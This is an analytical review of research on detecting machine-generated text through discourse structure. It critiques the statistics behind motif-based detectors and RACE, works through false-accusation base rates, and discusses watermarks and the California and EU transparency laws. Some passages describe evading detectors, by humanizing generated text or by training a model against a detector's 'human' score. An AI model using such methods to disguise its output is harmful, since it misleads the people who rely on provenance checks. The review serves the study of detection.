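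The scientific texts are abstracts of articles, according to *MAGE*, so the explanation for them also needs correcting. Kim and colleagues call them descriptions of tables and suggest that the human authors used Temporal and Manner-Means relations to report changes in performance. The printed example of a Temporal relation, in which the authors derive a problem from a model and an algorithm then solves it, fits an abstract better.

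### Does paraphrasing spare the upper tree?

To explain why structure should resist paraphrasing, Kim and colleagues compared the upper and lower parts of the graphs of original and paraphrased documents. The upper part consists of all nodes within three edges of the root, and the lower part of the EDUs and every node one edge away from them. For each part, they averaged the motif features over all originals and over all paraphrases, then took the absolute difference between the two averages. The differences were larger in the lower part, as they had predicted.

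The prediction is plausible, but the measurement is a weak test of it. The paper averages across documents before subtracting, so changes in individual documents can cancel out. If paraphrasing removes a Contrast from one essay and adds one to another, the averages stay the same even though both trees have changed. Measuring the distance between each document and its own paraphrase would avoid this problem.

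The two parts also overlap heavily in short texts. In the graph of the Steve Jobs passage, the upper part contains 11 of the 13 nodes, the lower part contains 12, and 10 are in both. Weighted average depth adds another bias, because the same change in frequency produces a larger difference low in the tree than near the top.

Even a clean result would not show whether the upper structure helps a detector, because the motif features cover the whole graph, including the parts that paraphrasing disturbs. The detector also gained only 0.02 on paraphrased text. Kim and colleagues could have trained one detector on upper motifs and another on lower ones, then compared how much performance each lost after paraphrasing. Sentence-by-sentence rewording is also the easiest case for their hypothesis because it keeps the sentences in order, whereas a model that rewrites the whole document can move the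 conclusion to the front.

### Formality and document length

Kim and colleagues also scored the formality of every text with a publicly available classifier and correlated the scores with the frequency of "hyp." edges in the text's motifs. These are neutral edges that connect a relation to its parts. The correlation was 0.39 for human texts and 0.08 for machine texts. The researchers take this as a hint that people write more formally when they write in a more structured way.

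A correlation of 0.39 accounts for about 15% of the variance. Differences between genres could produce it even if formality and structure were unrelated within each genre. Scientific abstracts, for example, are more formal than Reddit posts, and their discourse trees probably differ too. The paper gives no figures for single genres. Machine texts might also show a weaker correlation simply because their formality varies less. The classifier was trained on single sentences, a limitation that Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

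There is a more basic difficulty with the count of "hyp." edges. Every relation adds exactly two of them and one labelled edge, so they make up two-thirds of the edges in any of these graphs, whatever its shape, if a two-way edge counts once. Within the single triads, their number also depends only on $n$, the number of units:

$$\frac{\text{"hyp." edges in all single triads}}{\text{number of single triads}}=\frac{8n-14}{5n-9}$$

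A rambling post and a tightly argued essay with 50 units each would get the same value. Texts of equal length can get different values only because of the choice of motifs, the larger motifs or the treatment of two-way edges. None of these seems likely to make the value a good measure of how structured a text is.

Document length also weakens the evidence from the 0.99 correlation between selected triads and the graph attention network's influential edges, because longer documents have more triads and more edges. The total numbers of connected triads, $5n-9$, and of edges, $3n-3$, correlate perfectly across documents. To show that the network relies on the selected motifs, Kim and colleagues would have to compare documents of equal length, or check whether influential edges fall inside those motifs more often than other edges do.

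### Are human texts more evenly branched, and more varied?

In an appendix, Kim and colleagues test whether documents resemble a chain, in which units are added one after another to a growing whole, or branch evenly. They measure this by the average shortest path, the mean number of edges between two nodes, which they expect to be short in chains and long in branching graphs. Human texts had longer paths than machine texts in Reddit stories (7.62 against 6.54), Yelp reviews (7.81 against 6.85) and, only just, Reddit arguments (4.67 against 4.52). Machine texts had slightly longer paths in news (8.96 against 8.70) and abstracts (4.87 against 4.66). Kim and colleagues interpret the first three results as evidence that human writing branches more evenly.

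The expectation is backwards, at least if paths may follow an edge in either direction. Two graphs with the same number of units show this:

| Units | Average path, chain | Average path, balanced tree |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.13 | 2.83 |
| 64 | 21.83 | 7.43 |

In a chain, a path between distant units passes through most of the levels between them, while in a balanced tree every unit is only a few steps from the root. Longer paths would therefore suggest chains, but they could equally suggest longer texts, since both columns grow with the number of units and the paper does not adjust for length. Kim and colleagues' link between Joint relations and even branching is also doubtful, because parts of equal importance can differ in size and the parser can turn a plain list into a chain of nested Joints.

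The abstract of *Threads of Subtlety* makes a broader claim, that human-written texts "exhibit more structural variability". The natural evidence would be a measure of how much the texts in each group differ from one another, such as the average distance between the motif features of two human reviews, compared with the same average for two machine reviews. The paper contains no such measure. It reports differences between averages, which don't show whether one group varies more than the other. The one standard deviation given with the motif comparison, 0.0015, describes how the human–machine difference varies across motifs, not how much the texts vary.

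Das and colleagues offer some support, because the mix of motifs varied more between genres in their human texts than in their machine-generated ones. This result doesn't show whether two people reviewing the same restaurant differ more than two outputs of one model.

DeepfakeTextDetect would need careful handling in such a test. Its Yelp portion has 37,706 human reviews, while the 26,235 machine reviews all start from the same 1,000 originals. The human reviews might look more varied just because they cover far more restaurants and occasions. But the machine reviews come from 27 models of very unequal quality, which would make them more varied too. A fair comparison would use many human answers and many outputs of a single model to the same prompt, at similar lengths. HC3 comes closer, with three human answers to each question in its Reddit portion, but Guo and colleagues collected only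 one ChatGPT answer to most questions because repeated answers differed so little.

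## Later tests, and what the method offers for tracing authorship

The datasets in *Threads of Subtlety* label every text as either human-written or machine-written, but much writing now involves both. People ask a model to polish a draft, or they rework a model's essay until it seems human. Li and colleagues point out that academic policies often permit polishing without disclosure but prohibit disguising generated text to evade a detector. Their detector, RACE, therefore sorts texts into four classes: human-written, human-written but polished by a model, model-generated, and "humanized", meaning generated text revised to seem human.

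### Creator and editor

RACE assumes that a text's organisation reflects its creator and its wording reflects its editor. A human essay polished by a machine should therefore have human organisation and machine wording, while a humanized machine essay should have machine organisation and human wording. Li and colleagues examined this on 16,000 scientific texts, essays, news articles and creative works from the HART benchmark. The machine texts come from six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

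For each text, they counted how often each RST relation occurs. They then compared the counts $a$ and $b$ of two versions of the same text by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when both versions use the relations in the same proportions:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

| Versions compared | Mean similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human and polished | 0.92 | 0.08 |
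| Human and generated | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Human and humanized | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Generated and polished | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Generated and humanized | 0.95 | 0.07 |

The averages fit the idea, but the gap between 0.92 and 0.84 is no larger than one standard deviation, so the two sets of pairs overlap heavily. Polishing also made the human texts more similar to the generated ones, raising the similarity from 0.84 to 0.89.

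Cosine similarity can also be high for texts whose discourse structures differ. It ignores the order and nesting of relations, and a text with five Elaborations and two Contrasts scores 0.97 against one with four and three. More importantly, a detector never has the original to compare with, so it can work only if polished texts resemble human texts in general. Li and colleagues' class averages offer some evidence that they do. Attribution was unusually common in human texts, even after polishing, and Elaboration was unusually common in generated texts, even after humanizing.

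RACE gives each EDU a vector by averaging the token vectors from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and starts each relation node with the average of all the EDUs below it. A graph network then passes information along the edges, with different weights for each relation label, and the classifier uses only the root's final vector. The network has two layers, and information travels one edge per layer, so if the edges follow the tree, only labels near the root can affect the result. The wording of every EDU still contributes, because the root's starting vector is an average of them all.

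The "humanized" class contains 1,015 texts and includes only generated texts that human annotators or grammar-correction tools revised. If one model rewrote another model's text, Li and colleagues counted the result as model-generated. If a student asked a chatbot to make a generated essay sound human, the revised essay would therefore also count as model-generated.

### Longformer with motifs, tested again

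Li and colleagues also trained Longformer with motifs on the four classes. The table shows its detection rate at 1% false positives, averaged over the classes, alongside the rates for three other detectors. CoCo, like RACE, uses discourse information, but it links sentences through the people and things they mention. RoBERTa receives only the text.

| Detector | Ordinary split | All versions of a source kept together |
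|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 75.4% | 78.6% |
| CoCo | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Longformer with motifs | 77.2% | 62.8% |
| RACE | 83.1% | 81.9% |

In the ordinary split, a detector may train on a human essay and then be tested on the polished version, so it can benefit from what it learned about that particular essay. The stricter split prevents this by keeping all versions of a source text in the same partition. Longformer with motifs lost 14 points under the stricter split, and its rate for polished texts fell from 69.6% to 39.2%.

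Li and colleagues did not run plain Longformer, so this result, though it looks bad for motifs, is not a clean test of them. RoBERTa is a different model, so the comparison cannot show whether the motifs helped a weak base detector or harmed a good one. Li and colleagues report repeated runs only for RACE and its variants. One variant's results differed by about three points between runs, so differences of a few points between the other detectors may be chance, though 14 points would be a lot to attribute to chance.

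The ranking also depends on the measure. On the ordinary split, Longformer with motifs had the highest AUROC, 98.2 compared with 98.0 for RACE. (AUROC measures how well a detector ranks texts, regardless of threshold; 100 is perfect.) With 5% false positives allowed, its detection rate was 91.9%, slightly below RoBERTa's 92.5%. On the stricter split, RACE had the lowest AUROC of the four detectors but the best detection rate with 1% false positives allowed. The detectors differ mainly in how they handle the few texts with extreme scores, and the threshold has to be set among those scores to keep false accusations rare.

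On the public datasets, *Threads of Subtlety* reported its largest gain for unfamiliar text. Li and colleagues also examined this by training on three of the four kinds of writing and testing on the fourth. Longformer with motifs caught an average of 59% for scientific texts, 48% for essays, 35% for news and 32% for creative writing. RACE did better on the first three and about the same on the last. The comparison again left out Longformer without motifs, so the effect of the motifs can't be isolated, but they clearly did not make the detector robust at a strict threshold.

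### Markers change with the model and the subject

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) provide some context for the 2024 gain in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*. They extended the MAGE dataset with newer models and trained a simple linear classifier on 284 features, which covered vocabulary, grammar and emotional language, among others, but not RST relations. They also retrained plain Longformer on the same texts.

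On unfamiliar subjects and models, the simple classifier had an F1 score of 0.81 and Longformer had 0.70. Yet Longformer's AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.892 against 0.883. It ranked the texts at least as well, and its F1 score was 0.11 lower because its threshold was poorly placed for them. This makes it more plausible that Longformer's 0.08 gain from motifs came from a better-placed threshold.

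Most of the features were also unreliable outside the setting in which the classifier learned them. It scored 0.88 when El Attar and colleagues trained and tested it on text from the models of EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, but only 0.53 when they trained it on every other model family and tested it on EleutherAI's. The subject mattered as well. Leaving scientific writing out of the training data did no harm, but leaving out one collection of short stories lowered the score on those stories from 0.93 to 0.70. Only lexical richness, the variety of a text's vocabulary, consistently helped with unfamiliar model families. This raises doubts about the motivation for discourse motifs, which were supposed to improve on surface features such as vocabulary.

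Rhetorical structure varies between models too. In the introductions that Sadallah and colleagues studied, human authors used 59.5% of their segments to establish the research territory, compared with 70.1% for GPT-5.5 and 54.4% for Qwen3.5. A detector that treated a high share as a sign of machine writing would therefore work for GPT-5.5 but fail for Qwen3.5. The prompt also affects the share, which fell from 60.6% to 46.8% for Gemma 4 when the prompt defined the rhetorical moves.

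The models all used a narrower range of structures than the human authors. The most common sequence of three steps appeared in 25% of the human introductions, but in 33% to 57% of the generated ones, depending on the model, under the basic prompt. In blind judgements, a human reader told generated introductions from originals 90% of the time, relying almost entirely on rhetorical structure. This is better evidence than anything in *Threads of Subtlety* that recent models organise text differently from people, although it comes from one conventional genre in one field. Uniformity is also easier to see in a collection than in a single document, because an introduction that follows the most common pattern may be the work of a person who writes conventionally.

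### Training models to organise text as people do

Structural markers may also disappear because developers train models to avoid them. In *Align to Structure*, Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) used the motif detector as a training reward, a use that *Threads of Subtlety* had anticipated in its ethics statement. The two papers have the same first and last authors, and the later one appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026.

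They began by having Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, write essays. Longformer with motifs scored each essay for how human it seemed, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model to raise the score. To get around the parser's length limit, they split each essay into chunks of roughly 400 to 512 tokens, parsed the chunks separately and pooled the motif counts. The counts therefore leave out relations between chunks, so they provide little direct reward for improving an essay's overall plan.

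A single score at the end of a long essay also gives the model little guidance about which words earned it. Kim and colleagues therefore added a reward for tokens that belong to motifs more typical of human writing:

$$r_{\text{token}}=\frac{1}{2\cdot\text{number of tokens}}$$

In the paper's illustration, each token in a three-token motif receives a reward of one-sixth, and each token in a two-token motif receives one-quarter. Either kind of motif therefore adds half a point, so two motifs outweigh the classifier's reward of 0.85 for the whole text. If the training worked as illustrated, a model could gain more by adding more rewarded motifs than by making the whole essay convincing. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model limits this.

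The share of human-typical motifs rose for about 50 batches and then levelled off. With an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences, the share slowly declined. This suggests that some of the structural difference between human and model writing comes from how developers tune the models, and that different tuning can reduce it.

Kim and colleagues wanted better long-form writing, and they have a reasonable case. Long generated essays often ramble or repeat themselves, and better organisation would help readers. GPT-4o judged 700-token essays on 1,000 prompts and preferred those from the structurally trained models to those from the baselines. The motif reward also improved summaries of US government reports, raising their single-word overlap with expert summaries (ROUGE-1) from 53.2 to 55.9. Ordinary preference training raised it only to 53.3.

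No human readers compared the essays, however, and a sample printed with the paper is poor. It presents John Stuart Mill as a leading relativist who saw no objective standard of right and wrong, although he defended utilitarianism as such a standard. It then calls both justice and the ban on murder universal principles, giving almost the same reason for each in almost the same words. Kim and colleagues also trained a version of the model to get higher grades for flow, organisation and balance from a larger language model. Those grades had little or no correlation with the motif classifier's scores, so the classifier's measure of human-like organisation evidently differs from the larger model's measure of good organisation.

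Even if the essays are mediocre, the experiment shows a problem for detection, because anyone who has a detector can train a model to get higher "human" scores from it. The classifier uses words as well as motifs, so part of the improvement may have come from vocabulary. Kim and colleagues did not test whether other detectors could still identify the essays as machine-generated.

### What a flagged essay proves

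A text's provenance is its history, including which parts a person or a model wrote or revised. Different histories can lead to similar texts. One student might write a detailed outline and have a model turn it into prose, while another takes a model's outline and writes every sentence alone. Neither case fits RACE's four classes well. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that real documents may go through longer chains of editing.

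Motif counts describe the whole document, so they cannot show which paragraph came from a model. Judging each paragraph separately would leave less evidence for each decision. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* derives how much text the best possible detector needs when a share $\alpha$ of the sentences looks human. If the sentences are independent, the number of sentences needed grows in proportion to $1/(1-\alpha)^2$, so a text that is half human-like needs about four times as many as one that is machine-like throughout.

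Even for whole documents, a detector's score means little without the base rate, the share of texts that are machine-written. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, 500 of them machine-written, with a detector that catches 56% of the machine-written essays and flags 1% of the human ones. The 56% is the rate that Longformer with motifs reached for generated text on the stricter split.

- It flags 280 of the 500 machine-written essays and misses 220.
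- It flags 95 of the 9,500 human essays.
- Of the 375 flagged essays, 95 are human, or about 25%.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of machine-written essays, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of human essays that it flags, then

$$P(\text{human}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f+\pi t}$$

| Assumption changed | Human share of flagged essays |
|---|---|
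| None | 25% |
| The detector catches 75%, as RACE did | 20% |
| The detector flags 2% of human essays | 40% |
| The detector flags 0.1% of human essays | 3% |
| Only 100 of the 10,000 essays are machine-written | 64% |

The false-positive rate matters a great deal to innocent students, while even a much better catch rate barely helps them. The 1% false-positive rate is an assumption. Li and colleagues set it over all texts outside the class in question, including polished and humanized ones, so the rate for purely human texts could be higher or lower. A university's students may also write differently from the people in HART. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* cites evidence that detectors may misclassify work by non-native English speakers, so the rate for that group could be much higher even if the average is low. Li and colleagues advise against acting on RACE's predictions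 without further manual checks.

### Watermarks, signed records and the law

A watermark makes false accusations easier to control because the provider puts the evidence into the text. Suppose a generator favours a secret, randomly chosen half of its vocabulary. A person who doesn't know the secret will use favoured tokens about half the time, so a 200-token text should contain about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200\times 0.5\times 0.5}\approx 7$. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above the expected count, which would happen by chance in fewer than one text in 10,000. This calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, which may not hold when phrases are repeated.

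That error rate follows from the random choice of tokens, so it should be about the same for a fluent novelist and a student writing in a second language. A structural detector's error rate has to be estimated from samples of human writing, and may not hold for other groups of writers. But a watermark depends on the provider, weakens under paraphrase, and cannot easily distinguish a generated essay from a human draft that a model has polished, since the model produced the final words in both cases. Structure might help tell these two apart if RACE's idea about creators and editors holds up.

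Signed metadata records a file's origin and changes, with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that someone can still remove this record, although an invisible watermark or a stored fingerprint may make it recoverable. Prose is especially hard to trace this way because anyone can copy the words without the metadata.

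The California act took effect on 2 August 2026. It required large providers to put hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio and to offer a tool that recognises their own systems' output. TechInformed reported that month that these duties did not extend to text. The August version of SB 1000, a bill to amend the act, would have removed the threshold of one million monthly users and replaced the detection tool with one for verifying disclosures. The bill became law on 30 September (CalMatters, 2026).

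The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. In June, the European Commission (2026) published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. Its signatories promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

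The exceptions matter for student essays and much other everyday writing. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists source code, translations, short outputs such as captions, and standard editing that leaves the substance and meaning unchanged. So a human draft that a model has lightly polished may lawfully carry no mark. An unmarked essay could also be a person's unaided work, or a model's work with its mark removed. To tell these apart, a reader has only the text and any drafts the writer kept.
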